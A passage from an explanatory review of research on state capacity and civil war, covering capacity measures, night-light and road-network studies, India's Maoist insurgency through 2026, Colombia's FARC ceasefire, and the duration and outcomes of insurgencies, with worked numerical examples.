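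Both scores make sense. Belarus was stable and its government had tight control over society, which the fragility index rewards, but its officials had little independence and were not impartial. For a theory of insurgency the fragility score may be more relevant, since rebels would have had trouble hiding in Belarus however unfair its courts were. But Belarus gets that score partly because the index counts stability and the absence of violence as strengths, so using it to explain peace would come close to the circular argument Kocher describes.

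Libya shows that the disagreement between these measures can matter for forecasts. In 2009 it scored 0.72 on the fragility index and 0.05 on impartiality, and two years later it had a civil war. One case can't establish which measure is better, but it shows that a state can look strong on one of them shortly before a civil war.

The seven measures correlate strongly with one another across all countries. But when Vaccaro repeated published studies of democracy and state capacity with different measures, the conclusions often changed, and in the worst cases reversed. He recommends choosing the measure that best fits the theory, or checking the result with several. The measures agree most about very weak states, such as Somalia, and very strong ones, such as Denmark. No country in sub-Saharan Africa was among the 20 with the largest disagreements, so the choice of measure may matter less there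 than in the Middle East or Eastern Europe.

### Do these measures predict civil war?

Fjelde and de Soysa (2009), in *Coercion, Co-optation, or Cooperation?*, distinguish three ways a government can prevent rebellion. It can deter rebels by force, win over potential rebels with benefits, or earn enough trust that people cooperate more or less willingly. They compared countries from 1961 to 2004 and found that high government spending on what they call political goods, together with trustworthy institutions, predicted peace better than coercive capacity did.

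This result seems to weaken a theory that emphasises police and soldiers, but it counts more heavily against the idea that a bigger army will prevent insurgency than against the weak-state account as a whole. Coercive capacity is hard to measure, as the police figures show, and a badly measured cause will seem less important than it is. Trust may also affect policing, because a villager who trusts local officials to protect informers is more likely to talk. Fjelde and de Soysa themselves argue that cooperation from society adds to the state's capacity to keep the peace.

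Dictatorships offer a different comparison because many rely heavily on force. *Sins of Omission and Commission*, a dissertation on the quality of government, found a lower risk of civil conflict under single-party regimes than under military or multiparty authoritarian regimes. It attributes the difference to a ruling party's ability to coerce people and buy their support. Researchers can observe whether a single party governs before a war starts, so the comparison isn't circular. It doesn't settle whether the party's capacity explains the lower risk, a question that also arose for the communist countries of Eastern Europe.

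*Governance and Civil War Onset* (Fearon 2011) is the most direct test of Fearon and Laitin's interpretation. It uses three sets of governance ratings, including the International Country Risk Guide. Richer countries get better ratings and also have fewer civil wars, so Fearon looked at countries that were governed worse than their income would predict. In the journal version, *Fragilité des États, indicateurs de gouvernance et risque de guerre civile*, he reports that these countries had a higher risk of civil war over the following five to ten years.

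Fearon compares countries with similar incomes, so poverty alone can't explain the result. He also uses ratings from years before the outbreak, so the war can't have lowered them directly. He found, too, that when a country's governance improved, its later risk of conflict tended to fall. But something else, such as a peace settlement or a better ruler, could have both improved governance and reduced the risk.

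The ratings cover more than policing, however. Officials who take bribes from importers lower a country's score without making it easier for insurgents to hide. Fearon's results are therefore good evidence that bad government raises the risk of civil war, but weaker evidence that it does so by letting insurgents escape detection. Bad government also isn't enough on its own to cause civil war. Fearon (2010) notes in *Memo on Security, Governance, and Development* that some very small countries are badly governed but largely immune to civil war.

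### War and the fear of war weaken states

Civil war damages the institutions that these measures describe. Suppose a government collects taxes worth 15 percent of national income, evenly across its territory, and rebels take a fifth of the country. Even if the economy doesn't shrink, revenue falls to 12 percent. A researcher who compared capacity and war in the same year would find that weak states have more wars, even though the war came first.

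Thies (2010), in *Of rulers, rebels, and revenue*, treats state capacity and civil war as affecting each other. In his theory, rulers and rebels are both predators seeking revenue, including from primary commodities. A capable state should deter rebels, but a civil war should also affect the state's capacity. Estimating either effect while ignoring the other would give a misleading answer.

Measuring capacity before the war solves only part of this problem. Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, model capacity as an investment that governments make with the future in mind and that depends partly on the risk of conflict. A ruler who expects to be overthrown has little reason to pay for a land register that his successor will use. Capacity could then be low ten years before a war because people already expected one, so measuring it early would not show whether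 low capacity caused the war.

In a 2010 memo, Fearon counts only three countries where violent conflict or state collapse was then crippling development: Afghanistan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. He thinks the conventional view greatly exaggerates how much current conflict causes poor economic performance. Many more than three countries were poor and badly governed at the time, so ongoing wars can't be the main reason for state weakness worldwide, although earlier wars may have contributed.

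### Is there anything left for income to explain?

If income predicts war only because poor states are weak, it should stop predicting war once researchers control for capacity. Income did stop predicting war in the comparison that measured state reach by roads, telephones and urban population. Fearon's governance results show that governance matters at a given income, but they don't rule out that income also matters at a given level of governance. He nevertheless concludes that poor countries are at greater risk of violent conflict because of poor governance and weak institutions.

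The effect of state capacity is hard to separate from that of income because the two are so closely related. Hanson and Sigman's capacity index has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of income per head. In a regression on two variables this correlated, the standard error of each coefficient is about 63 percent larger than if they were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.79²) = 1.63). That alone could cause either variable to lose statistical significance.

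Errors in measuring capacity create another difficulty. Suppose that the risk of war depends on true capacity, with an effect of β (beta), and that income has no effect at all. Let ρ be the correlation between true capacity and income, and let s be the variance of the random error in measured capacity, with true capacity and income both scaled to have a variance of 1. A linear regression on measured capacity and income will then give these coefficients:

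Capacity: β(1 − ρ²)/(1 + s − ρ²)

Income: βρs/(1 + s − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.79 and s is 0.25, error makes up a fifth of the variation in measured capacity. The coefficient on measured capacity is then 0.60β and the coefficient on income is 0.32β. Income would appear to have about a third of the effect of true capacity, although by assumption it has none. If capacity were measured perfectly, both s and the income coefficient would be zero.

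Bias in the ratings can produce the opposite mistake. If experts assume that rich countries are well governed, their ratings partly measure income, and controlling for the ratings will remove some of income's real effect. Whether the income effect remains or disappears under these controls is therefore only weak evidence about whether poverty matters in its own right.

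## Do insurgencies start where the state is absent, and end when it arrives?

Within a country, the weak-state account predicts that rebels survive in the districts that officials and police rarely reach. We can't test this with national income or indices of national capacity, because they average those districts together with the capital. Chechnya had less than 1 percent of Russia's population, so conditions there before its war barely affected Russia's national averages.

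The pattern between countries can be the reverse of the pattern inside them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states have 100 districts each, and that the weak state has officials in 20 and the strong state in 80. In the weak state, the chance of an outbreak each year is 0.04 percent in a district with officials and 0.01 percent in a district without them. In the strong state, both chances are a tenth as large. The weak state then has about a 1.6 percent chance of a new war each year, and the strong state about 0.34 percent. Comparing the two countries would suggest that wars start where officials are missing, yet in both countries a district with officials is four times as likely to have an outbreak as one without.

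### Wars start in better-lit places

Koren and Sarbahi (2017), in *State Capacity, Insurgency and Civil War*, found much the same pattern in real data. They measured state presence by the electric light that satellites detect at night, because it covers the whole world in small units. In poor countries the state supplies most of the electricity, and places with government offices tend to get it first. They divided the land into cells about 55 km across and counted how many of the roughly 3,000 one-kilometre squares in each cell gave off any light.

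They checked this measure against records from three countries. Better-lit districts in Ghana had more government employees, better-lit states in Brazil paid more federal tax, and better-lit parts of Andhra Pradesh in India had more health centres. They also compared Mizoram in India with Chin State, just across the border in Myanmar. Both are mountainous and forested, and their people are ethnically related, but India had set up an administration across most of Mizoram, while Myanmar had established little control over Chin State. At night Mizoram's administrative towns are bright, while in Chin State only the capital, Hakha, stands out.

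Koren and Sarbahi compared whole countries between 1992 and 1999 and found more civil wars in those with less light at night. Income per head no longer predicted war once the model included light, as we would expect from the weak-state account.

Within countries, however, the relationship reversed. The data contain 113 outbreaks of conflicts with at least 25 deaths between 1992 and 2008, or about one for every 8,000 cell-years (one cell observed for one year). Doubling the number of lit squares in a cell went with 36 percent higher odds of an outbreak (2^0.442 = 1.36; 95 percent confidence interval about 22 to 51 percent). The model used country fixed effects to compare places in the same country, and it controlled for local population and economic output.

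This result concerns the risk in each cell, but a weak country may have so many dark cells that many of its wars start in them anyway. In the invented example, half of the weak state's outbreaks would happen in districts without officials.

Mountainous cells and cells near a border also had more outbreaks. Fearon and Laitin would expect this, since mountains and borders help rebels escape. Koren and Sarbahi doubt that explanation for mountains, because their model already uses light to account for state presence. But a cell 55 km across can contain both a bright district town and dark hills. Rebels who attack the town and retreat to the hills would produce this combination of results, and the cells are too large to rule that out.

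### Why would rebels start near the state?

One of Koren and Sarbahi's three explanations is what they call rebel gravitation. Rebels who want to defeat a government have to attack it, so they go where its barracks and offices are. In Burundi in 1972, Hutu rebels and their allies attacked barracks and provincial administrators' buildings in the south and seized armouries. The MPLA, an Angolan independence movement, opened its war against Portugal by attacking police garrisons and a prison in Luanda. Towns also have more money to extort and more officials to influence. A former police chief of Mizoram admitted that insurgents had a powerful presence in the state capital, where they met officials, politicians and newspaper editors.

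Elite fragmentation means members of a ruling group fall out and fight. Their followers are usually in or near a centre of power. Yoweri Museveni had been defence minister in Uganda's transitional government before he took up arms against President Milton Obote in 1981.

The remaining explanation, expansion reaction, is that people revolt because the state has arrived. Sudan's government extended its presence in Darfur while marginalising the region's non-Arab population. When non-Arab groups rebelled, they first attacked provincial authorities, police stations and military bases. Koren, in *When Fighting Breaks Out*, gives the example of Afghanistan in the 1970s, where the spread of government institutions into some regions met with resentment and violence.

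Only expansion reaction conflicts with the weak-state account. A band can attack a barracks in a town and then live in the hills, and Koren and Sarbahi acknowledge that most of the African wars they describe under rebel gravitation moved to the countryside, where rebels could operate more easily. Museveni's war also began near the centre of Ugandan power but was fought mostly in rural areas. Fearon and Laitin's argument is about where rebels can survive after the first attack, and the location of that attack shows only what they wanted to hit.

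### What else could the lights measure?

Lights also reflect wealth and population. Müller-Crepon, Hunziker and Cederman (2021), in *Roads to Rule, Roads to Rebel*, object that Koren and Sarbahi's measure has trouble distinguishing local state capacity from development. The comparison of whole countries illustrates the problem. Let L be the number of lit squares in a country and P its population. The two enter the model as logarithms, with coefficients of −1.034 and 1.176, and we can rearrange them:

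−1.034 ln(L) + 1.176 ln(P) = −1.034 ln(L/P) + 0.142 ln(P)

The model therefore mainly compares countries by lit area per person, which is probably higher in rich countries. Income may have stopped predicting war because lit area per person measures much the same thing, rather than because light captures state capacity better.

Within countries, light still predicted outbreaks after Koren and Sarbahi controlled for population and economic output. But estimates of local output are rough in poor countries, so light may capture part of the effect of wealth.

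Governments may also put lights where they expect trouble. Koren and Sarbahi list national security among the reasons states extend their reach, and mention the forts and outposts the British built along colonial India's frontiers. If a government builds garrisons in rebellious regions, light will predict war even if the garrisons do nothing to cause it. The comparison of Mizoram with Chin State has a similar weakness because it uses lights from 2012, decades after Mizoram's insurgency, and so can't show how strong the state was there when the insurgency began.

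Koren and Sarbahi reply that small conflicts in remote areas rarely bring a large expansion of the state, and that they measured light before each outbreak. They accept that this does not entirely remove the problem. A government that foresees a rebellion may start building years before it.

### Poor places and remote places

The evidence on local income fits the weak-state account better. Researchers compared estimates of local output per person in 1990 with the places where fighting broke out over the next ten years, and found more outbreaks in poorer places. Once they included local income, national income explained nothing more. One of the outbreaks was at Likosane in Kosovo, where income per head was less than half the Yugoslav average.

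A town can be poor and still well lit if many people live in it, so this finding need not contradict the one about lights. The same research found an exception that fits Koren and Sarbahi's results. In very poor countries, places much richer than the national average had outbreaks at over six times the rate of the whole sample, though this estimate relies on only eight outbreaks. Local income is as ambiguous as national income, since a poor district may have both cheap recruits and few police.

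Distance is a more direct measure of how easily a government can reach people. Müller-Crepon and colleagues cite work by Tollefsen and Buhaug (2015), among others, which found that areas that were mountainous or far from the capital were particularly prone to civil conflict. Earlier research on road density in Africa was mixed, with one study finding fewer conflicts where roads were dense and another finding more.

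Müller-Crepon and colleagues have an explanation for this disagreement: roads help rebels as well as governments. A road from the capital lets police and officials reach a region, but roads within the region let local leaders recruit, tax and threaten people. What matters, they argue, is how well the government can reach an ethnic group compared with how well the group's members can reach one another. They call this relational state capacity, and their measure is equivalent to

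R = (1 + G)/(1 + C)

Here C is the average travel time in hours from the capital to a member of the group, and G is the average travel time between two members. A low R means the government is far away and the members are close together.

Suppose a group is 19 hours from the capital and its members are 4 hours apart. R is then 5/20, or 0.25. A new road that cuts the journey from the capital to 9 hours doubles R to 0.5. But if the same road also cuts travel between members to an hour and a half, R stays at 0.25 and the government gains no advantage over its rivals.

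Müller-Crepon and colleagues trained software to read Michelin's 1966 road maps of Africa and calculated travel times for the continent's ethnic groups. They then counted the armed groups and battles in each group's territory between 1997 and 2016. Because the maps are so old, governments are less likely to have planned the roads on them with these conflicts in mind. The researchers also simulated the road network that would best connect each country's population, and used it to isolate differences in R that came from where people lived. The results held, and controlling for night lights barely changed them.

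A 10 percent lower R went with 1.8 percent more rebel groups and militias and 1.3 percent more battles between them and the government. These effects are modest, but R varies widely. It is up to 350 percent higher in the west of the Democratic Republic of Congo than in the Kivus, in the east, which have a long history of civil war. Müller-Crepon and colleagues calculate that a difference this large goes with 60 percent fewer armed groups, but they seem to have multiplied a percentage effect that should compound. Compounding it gives roughly a quarter fewer in a region with many armed groups (4.5^−0.174 = 0.77).

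This evidence supports the weak-state account more strongly than the lights data contradict it, because it covers where armed groups operate over twenty years, not just where they first attack. It also qualifies the account, because an area the government cannot reach is less useful to rebels if they cannot get around in it either.

Rebels also attack along roads. In West Africa, 65 percent of the attacks, explosions and violence against civilians recorded between 2000 and 2024 happened within a kilometre of a road, according to Thurston's *New Journal Article and Blog Post on Violence and Roads*. People and vehicles are concentrated near roads, so the figure doesn't show that roads cause violence. Thurston writes that sparse, bad roads leave soldiers open to attack without necessarily letting them project force over long distances. A single road into a province may therefore give rebels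 a target without giving the government much control.

### What happens when the state moves in?

To test whether state expansion provokes a reaction, researchers need to measure changes in state presence, because a district where officials have worked for a century is different from one where they arrived last year, even if both look equally bright in satellite images. *How State Presence Leads to Civil Conflict* measures these changes using the accuracy of census data, which Lee and Zhang also used to measure legibility. It covers provinces in 74 countries over 25 years. Increases in state presence triggered civil conflict, particularly in the first five years, and the effect was stronger in remote and ethnically mixed regions.

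This is better evidence than the finding about lights that the state's arrival can provoke violence. But the same objection applies, since governments may extend their administration into regions where they already fear a revolt.

What the state brings may also matter. Research described by the Economic Research Forum found that American investment in Iraqi roads led to more attacks. Child found that among reconstruction projects during an insurgency between 2005 and 2009, health projects reduced violence while education projects provoked it. The effect of education projects was strongest in conservative areas, where opinion polls suggested that the projects turned people against the international forces. Clinics and schools both extend the government's reach, so a theory based only on reach would not predict this difference.

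Koren expects political openness and economic development to bring peace in the long run, even if building up a weak state causes more violence at first. If he is right, the weak-state account describes the long-run outcome but leaves out the dangerous period before it.

### Colonial rule and India's Maoists

India's Maoist, or Naxalite, insurgency began in 1967 at Naxalbari in West Bengal and spread through the forests and poor farming districts of central and eastern India. Some districts with similar forests, poverty and oppressed minorities never had it. Mukherjee (2013), in *Colonial Origins of Maoist Insurgency in India*, tries to explain the difference by how the British had governed each district.

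The British left local princes in charge of as much as two-fifths of India. In other areas, such as Bihar, they governed officially but relied on landlords, called zamindars, to collect land revenue and do some basic administration. Mukherjee counts both as indirect rule. He argues that they left few government institutions in the princely states and few officials in the countryside of the landlord districts, and that this weakness lasted after independence in 1947.

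He compared 415 districts, using a 2005 government list of those under Maoist control, which predates the movement's main expansion. Within the same modern Indian state, districts that princes or landlords had once run were more likely to be under Maoist control. When he compared districts regardless of state, the result for princely rule was not statistically significant.

The British may have left the most ungovernable districts to princes, in which case the land rather than colonial rule would explain the insurgency. To address this, Mukherjee used the timing of Britain's wars in Europe, which had nothing to do with local conditions in India. The wars strained the budget, so administrators in India were more inclined to sign treaties with rulers on the frontier than to take over their territory. When he relied on the differences in rule that the wars produced, princely rule still predicted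 Maoist control, but landlord rule did not always do so.

The government's list is an imperfect measure of rebel control because one of its criteria was how actively the police were fighting the Maoists. Mukherjee also found more Maoist control where more villages had primary schools, which he calls difficult to explain. A theory based on the absence of the state would predict less Maoist control in those areas.

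Colonial rule could also have caused rebellion by creating grievances. In later work, Mukherjee (2018) attributes Maoist control to ethnic inequality as well as state weakness. According to *Maoist Insurgency in Chhattisgarh* (Mukherjee 2021), princely rule in Bastar, now part of Chhattisgarh, produced both weak state capacity and despotic extraction of land revenue. If the same rulers neglected people and extorted money from them, we can't tell from their record which led to revolt.

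*Conquest and Conflict* uses data on 589 districts between 1980 and 2011 and reaches the opposite conclusion about British rule. It finds that rebellion was stronger where British influence was greater, even among the former princely states, and attributes this to land inequality, discrimination against tribes and low castes, and upper-caste control of the administration. Part of the disagreement may be about how to classify the landlord districts, which were officially under British rule, so a researcher could count their insurgencies as evidence for either side. Mukherjee (2021), in *Legacies of Colonial Indirect Rule*, argues that rival theories can't explain the full pattern of Maoist control. Both sides trace the insurgency to institutions the British left behind, but disagree about whether those institutions governed too little or too unfairly.

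### Jobs, information and local officials

India's government has also tried to reach villagers by giving them work. Its National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme offers every rural household up to 100 days of paid work on public projects. If poverty drives recruitment, violence should fall wherever the government introduces the scheme.

Researchers who studied the scheme write on a University of Exeter blog that it greatly reduced Maoist violence in the long run, but overwhelmingly in districts that already had the capacity to run it well. Where officials are weak, they explain, the money is unlikely to reach villagers, and corruption may deepen resentment and even fund rebels. Poverty and state weakness therefore interact, because work may keep men out of a rebellion but only a competent administration can provide it.

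Khanna and Zimmermann (2017), in *Fighting violence with the promise of development*, found that the scheme led to more police attacks and more insurgent attacks on civilians in the short run. They compared places just on either side of the cut-off for receiving the scheme, a method called regression discontinuity. Earlier results in Zimmermann (2014) suggest that police attacks drove the increase, and that the police also captured more Maoists.

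One explanation is that villagers who benefited from the scheme gave the police more information. In the informer's choice, the scheme may have raised B, the benefit of helping the government. Insurgents who lose their hiding places to informers have reason to punish civilians, which would explain the attacks on them. If so, violence may rise after the state arrives because the state has started to find rebels rather than because it has created new ones. A rise in violence is consistent with either cause, but knowing who attacks whom can help tell them apart.

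### India after the March 2026 deadline

In 2024 India's home minister, Amit Shah, set a deadline of 31 March 2026 for ending the insurgency, which was already shrinking. The number of affected districts fell from 96 in 2010 to 38 in 2024, according to *End of the Red Corridor* (Srivastava, 2026), an opinion piece that praises the government's campaign.

The final campaign concentrated on Bastar. Jansatta's *पिछले दो साल में यूं टूटी छत्तीसगढ़ में माओवाद की कमर* (2026), a Hindi report published on the day of the deadline, says that police had set up 103 new camps in Maoist areas since 2024, mainly in three districts of the Bastar region. Over the same period, security forces killed about 500 Maoists in the region, including the party's general secretary, known as Basavaraju, in May 2025. Maoists killed 42 members of the security forces, and 119 civilians also died.

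Most of the Maoists who left the movement surrendered or were arrested. Chhattisgarh's deputy chief minister, Vijay Sharma, said that more than 3,000 had surrendered in two years, and that the authorities had arrested more than 2,000 and killed more than 500, according to ETV Bharat's *31 માર્ચ નક્સલવાદની સમય મર્યાદા* (2026), a report in Gujarati. By these figures, about one in eleven was killed. The government also paid Maoists to surrender. Srivastava writes that senior members could get up to 500,000 rupees, 10,000 rupees a month for three years, and help with housing and work.

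Sharma said no armed Maoists remained in Chhattisgarh and the last 15 to 20 people were entering rehabilitation. The police chief for Bastar, Sundarraj P, was more cautious. He called the region nearly free of Maoists, but said the government would fully reach its goal only when the Maoists could no longer commit violence or intimidate villagers. In May, Shah declared the insurgency over nationwide (NDTV, *Naxalism Eradicated From India Before March 31 Deadline*). In October, he said eradicating it was only the first step towards addressing the damage it had done (Thakur 2026, *‘Naxalism ends, but sufferings remain’*).

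These claims come from the officials who ran the campaign and had promised to meet the deadline. The deaths and surrenders of so many leaders suggest that the organisation has at least suffered a severe defeat. Camps let the state stay in villages overnight, which should encourage people to inform. But the government was also killing leaders and paying fighters to surrender, and its claims don't show how much each policy contributed to the defeat. The earlier fall in the number of affected districts can't be due to camps that the police built after 2024.

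Shah also argued that development failed to reach Bastar because the Maoists were there, whereas the usual explanation is that the Maoists flourished because development had not reached it. Armed groups do keep officials out, so part of the link between weak government and insurgency probably exists because insurgency weakens government. But princes ruled Bastar long before there were any Maoists, so the insurgency can't explain why the state was weak there to begin with. Shah added that many areas without an insurgency were more backward than the Maoist ones, which is consistent with the weak-state account.

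The next few years should show whether control by soldiers can turn into ordinary government. Shah plans to turn about 70 of Bastar's roughly 200 security camps into public service centres. Sharma wants to convert about 400 camps across the state's interior into police stations, schools, hospitals or village council buildings. He expects most of the paramilitary forces in Bastar to leave by March 2027. If the Maoists return after that, the camps will have suppressed the insurgency without replacing it with a functioning administration.

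### Colombia, where the state did not arrive

In Colombia, a much larger insurgency stopped fighting even though the state had not moved in. The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla group, grew from about 850 fighters in 1978 to more than 16,000 in 2000. A military campaign then weakened it. The group declared a unilateral ceasefire during peace talks in December 2014 and signed a final agreement with the government in 2016. The ELN, a smaller guerrilla group with a similar history, stayed out of the agreement and continued to operate.

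Fajardo-Steinhäuser (2024), in *Peace Dividends*, used the ELN's areas to estimate what would have happened without the ceasefire. His method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in ELN municipalities from the change in FARC municipalities. For example, if displacement fell from 100 people to 40 in a FARC area and from 100 to 90 in an ELN area, the method would attribute a fall of 50 to the ceasefire. It assumes that both kinds of area would have changed by the same amount without the ceasefire.

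Forced displacement and clashes between armed groups fell by about 50 percent from their average before the ceasefire, and homicides fell by about 15 percent. Most of these reductions lasted until at least 2019, and he found no evidence that other criminal groups had taken over the areas the FARC left.

The state did not take over the FARC municipalities either. Their local governments had started out much weaker than those in the rest of the country, and Fajardo-Steinhäuser found no improvement in their tax revenue per head, their dependence on the national government or their administrative performance. Their economies did not improve either, even though violence had fallen. His summary measure of economic activity changed by −0.004 standard deviations, an estimate precise enough to rule out an increase of 0.06 or more. The few places where the state did arrive showed signs of small improvements.

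An insurgency can end because its leaders decide to stop, even if its home territory remains badly governed. The end of a war is therefore poor evidence that the state has grown stronger there.

Such a peace may not last. Fajardo-Steinhäuser cites reports from 2021 and 2022 that conflict was returning to Colombia, and he thinks this was probably because former fighters and local communities never got the economic opportunities they had been promised. Under the weak-state account, another possible reason is that anyone who wanted to start a new armed group in those areas would still have found few officials there to stop them.

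## Does state capacity decide who wins?

The FARC stopped fighting although the Colombian state had not moved into FARC territory, so the conditions that let a war start may differ from those that end it. Still, a government too weak to find rebels should also have trouble defeating them, so we might expect weak states to have longer wars and lose more of them.

The accumulation of unfinished wars in Fearon and Laitin's data might seem to show that wars were becoming harder to end, but just as many would have accumulated if nothing had changed. Suppose that r wars begin each year, that a war lasts D years on average, and that every war has the same chance of ending in any year. Starting from none, the number in progress after t years is

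N = rD(1 − exp(−t/D))

Fearon (2004) estimates in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* that civil wars last 11.1 years on average. At the actual rate of new wars, r = 2.31, the formula gives about 25 wars in progress after 55 years and 1.85 endings a year, which matches the actual totals.

Under the formula, the number of ongoing wars would rise quickly for twenty years and then level off, never passing 26, but the actual number rose almost in a straight line to 44 in 1994 before falling. The wars still going in 1999 had also lasted nearly 16 years on average, compared with the about 11 years the formula implies. One likely reason for these differences is that wars don't all have the same chance of ending. Of the 128 wars in Fearon's data, a quarter lasted two years or less, a quarter lasted at least 12, and 13 lasted at least 20.

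### What makes a war long?

Fearon grouped the wars in his data by length and looked for what the wars in each group had in common. Coups and popular revolutions were short. Wars lasted longest where rebels sold contraband such as opium, diamonds or coca, and where an ethnic minority at the edge of a country fought state-supported settlers over land, or fought over local oil or minerals. He calls these minority conflicts "sons of the soil" wars.

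| Kind of war | Number | Median length (years) | Median length of all other wars (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups and popular revolutions | 22 | 2.1 | 9.0 |
| Anticolonial wars | 13 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Sons of the soil | 21 | 23.2 | 5.8 |
| Rebels funded by contraband | 17 | 28.1 | 6.0 |

The answer depends largely on how the rebels fight. The leaders of a coup stake everything on one attempt to seize power in the capital, which succeeds if the army joins them and fails if it doesn't. Guerrillas near a border don't expect the government to collapse quickly, so they try to wear it down.

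The table comes from a search for patterns, and such a search usually turns up some by chance. Fearon writes that he should have set aside a third or a half of the wars for testing his results. Ten of the 17 contraband wars were still going on, so the median of 28.1 years is partly a projection.

Income predicts how long a war lasts much less reliably than whether one starts. In a simple comparison, wars are shorter in richer countries, but the difference is not statistically significant. Northern Ireland has a large effect on this result. When Fearon leaves it out, wars last seven years on average in a country at the ninetieth percentile of income ($3,458 per head), against 14.3 years at the tenth percentile ($403). Once he controls for the kind of war, an extra $1,000 of income is associated with a war about 9 percent shorter, but this estimate is not significant either.

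These controls may remove part of the effect of state weakness. Contraband and sons-of-the-soil wars are more common in poor countries. If poor states have long wars because they can't stop rebels from trafficking opium, then comparing only wars with the same source of money hides that effect of their weakness. *On the Duration of Civil War* (Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom, 2004) studied large conflicts from 1960 to 2000 and did find that wars last longer in poorer countries. The link between income and duration is plausible, but it depends on the choice of controls and, in Fearon's data, on a single case.

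A large population raises the risk of war and is also associated with longer wars. Moving from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile of population raises the expected length of a war from 8.6 to 14.6 years. The difference disappears when Fearon controls for the kind of war, because large countries have more sons-of-the-soil conflicts and fewer coups.

### Why don't the two sides make a deal?

Both sides lose money and lives in a long stalemate, so they ought to prefer a settlement, such as autonomy for the rebels' region. Fearon argues that rebels refuse because a government that offers autonomy when it is weak may cancel it after it recovers, and by then the rebels will have disarmed.

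A simplified version of his argument shows what the rebels have to weigh. Let autonomy be worth a to them each year, and let g be the yearly chance that the government recovers and takes it back. Autonomy then lasts 1/g years on average. If fighting is worth f a year and the war would otherwise go on for T years, the rebels accept only if

a/g > fT

In an invented example, a is 10, f is 3 and T is 10. If the government has a 50 percent chance of recovering each year, the deal is worth 20 and fighting is worth 30, so the war continues. If the chance is 20 percent, the deal is worth 50 and the rebels accept. But if diamond sales then raise f to 6, fighting is worth 60 and they refuse again.

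The model explains why contraband prolongs wars. It also explains why sons-of-the-soil wars are so hard to settle, since a government under pressure to find land for its majority has a lasting reason to break its promises. But it complicates the weak-state account, because a government's promises may become less believable while it is rapidly building up its army. A state that could bind itself to its promises, for example through courts that its leaders obey, could make peace more easily.

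Some governments may also prefer a weak army. In *Persistence of Civil Wars* (2010), Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that civilian leaders need a fairly strong army to defeat rebels, but that a strong army can overthrow those leaders where institutions are weak. Leaders whose income is barely affected by the war therefore keep the army small and let the rebellion continue. If they are right, governments sometimes choose to have low coercive capacity, and foreign money for the army would not necessarily change that choice.

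### Who wins?

Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND, an American research organisation, examined 89 insurgencies for *How Insurgencies End* (2010). They started from Fearon and Laitin's list, added more recent wars, and dropped 51 conflicts that were more like coups or short uprisings. Governments won 28 and insurgents won 26, while 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were still going on. The median insurgency lasted ten years.

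RAND found that the government's chances improved slightly the longer a war went on, although insurgents are often said to win if they merely survive. The relationship was weak, and wars last a long time only if the government can endure them.

Insurgents rarely succeeded in middle-income and urbanised countries, as we would expect if state capacity affects who wins as well as where wars begin. Regimes that were democracies in name only won one war and lost seven. In sub-Saharan Africa, where most states were poor, governments won five wars and lost 12, while in the rest of the world they won 23 and lost 14. But six of the African defeats came in wars against colonial or white-minority rule, and insurgents with those aims won almost everywhere, with the notable exception of the Mau Mau in Kenya. Portugal's colonial government in Angola collapsed because of a coup in Lisbon, which had little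 to do with how well the government policed Angolan villages.

Terrain made little difference to who won, although rough terrain helps predict where wars start. Mountains may help rebels survive without helping them take the capital.

Foreign support made a larger difference than terrain. Among wars with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won about two for every one they lost. When the sponsor withdrew completely, they won one for every four they lost. RAND describes this as one of its most robust findings, but sponsors may also abandon movements because they are already losing. Governments that received only indirect foreign support, such as money and equipment, lost more often than those that received none, perhaps because governments in trouble are the ones that need it.

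RAND's results are correlations, and the scoring relied on judgement. Analysts rated each war on dozens of characteristics and tended to choose a middle value when they knew little, which would make real relationships look weaker than they are.

### Officials, soldiers and trucks

A state may be strong in ways that help little against guerrillas. Karl DeRouen and David Sobek's *The Dynamics of Civil War Duration and Outcome* (2004) found that an effective bureaucracy made a rebel victory less likely, but a larger army did not reliably make a government victory more likely. This fits the argument that defeating insurgents depends on information. But governments enlarge armies that are losing, which would hide some of the benefit of a large army.

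An army's equipment can matter as well as its size. The blog post *Human Endeavor of War* (2009) describes a study by the political scientists Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, who examined the outcomes of 286 insurgencies since 1800. States routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but became much less likely to do so in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson attributed most of this decline to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War, which they measured by soldiers per vehicle.

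Lyall and Wilson's explanation is that soldiers on foot, who often had to find their own food, dealt with local people every day and learned who was who. A mechanised army brings its supplies from a distant base and sees villages mostly from inside vehicles, so it struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders and cannot reward or punish the right people. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one with far more vehicles than the other, and found the same pattern.

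After the First World War, nationalism also spread, rebels acquired better weapons, and voters in the imperial countries became less willing to pay for colonial wars. Armies with many vehicles mostly belonged to rich states, which often fought far from home in wars they could lose without serious harm to themselves. The comparison within Iraq avoids some of these problems, but it covers only two divisions.

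If Lyall and Wilson are right, coercive capacity has to be divided further, into the capacity to fight another army and the capacity to find insurgents. A tank regiment helps a state fight an army but may not help it at all to find twenty men in a valley, so a rich state can spend heavily on forces that are of little use against an insurgency.

Winning may in turn affect how strong the state becomes. Sobek and Thies argue in *Civil wars and contemporary state building* that governments that win are more likely to emerge with a stronger state if the war was short and the victory decisive. A government that wins after twenty years may therefore still have the weakness that allowed the war to start.

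### The insurgencies that strong states face

All these studies look only at wars that grew large enough to be included. A strong state stops most armed groups while they are small, so the few it ends up fighting are likely to be unusually hard to defeat. RAND acknowledges that its list leaves out groups that died early and that this may bias its results. In a draft of his paper on war duration, Fearon (2002) similarly suggests that if democracy prevents most civil wars, a democracy that has one is probably facing especially stubborn rebels.

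The bias can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical example, 100 armed bands form in a weak state and 100 in a strong one. In each state, 90 of the bands are fragile and 10 are hardy.

| | Weak state | Strong state |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile bands that grow into a war | 45 | 2 |
| Length of each of those wars | 3 years | 2 years |
| Hardy bands that grow into a war | 10 | 5 |
| Length of each of those wars | 20 years | 15 years |
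| Total number of wars | 55 | 7 |
| Average length | 6.1 years | 11.3 years |

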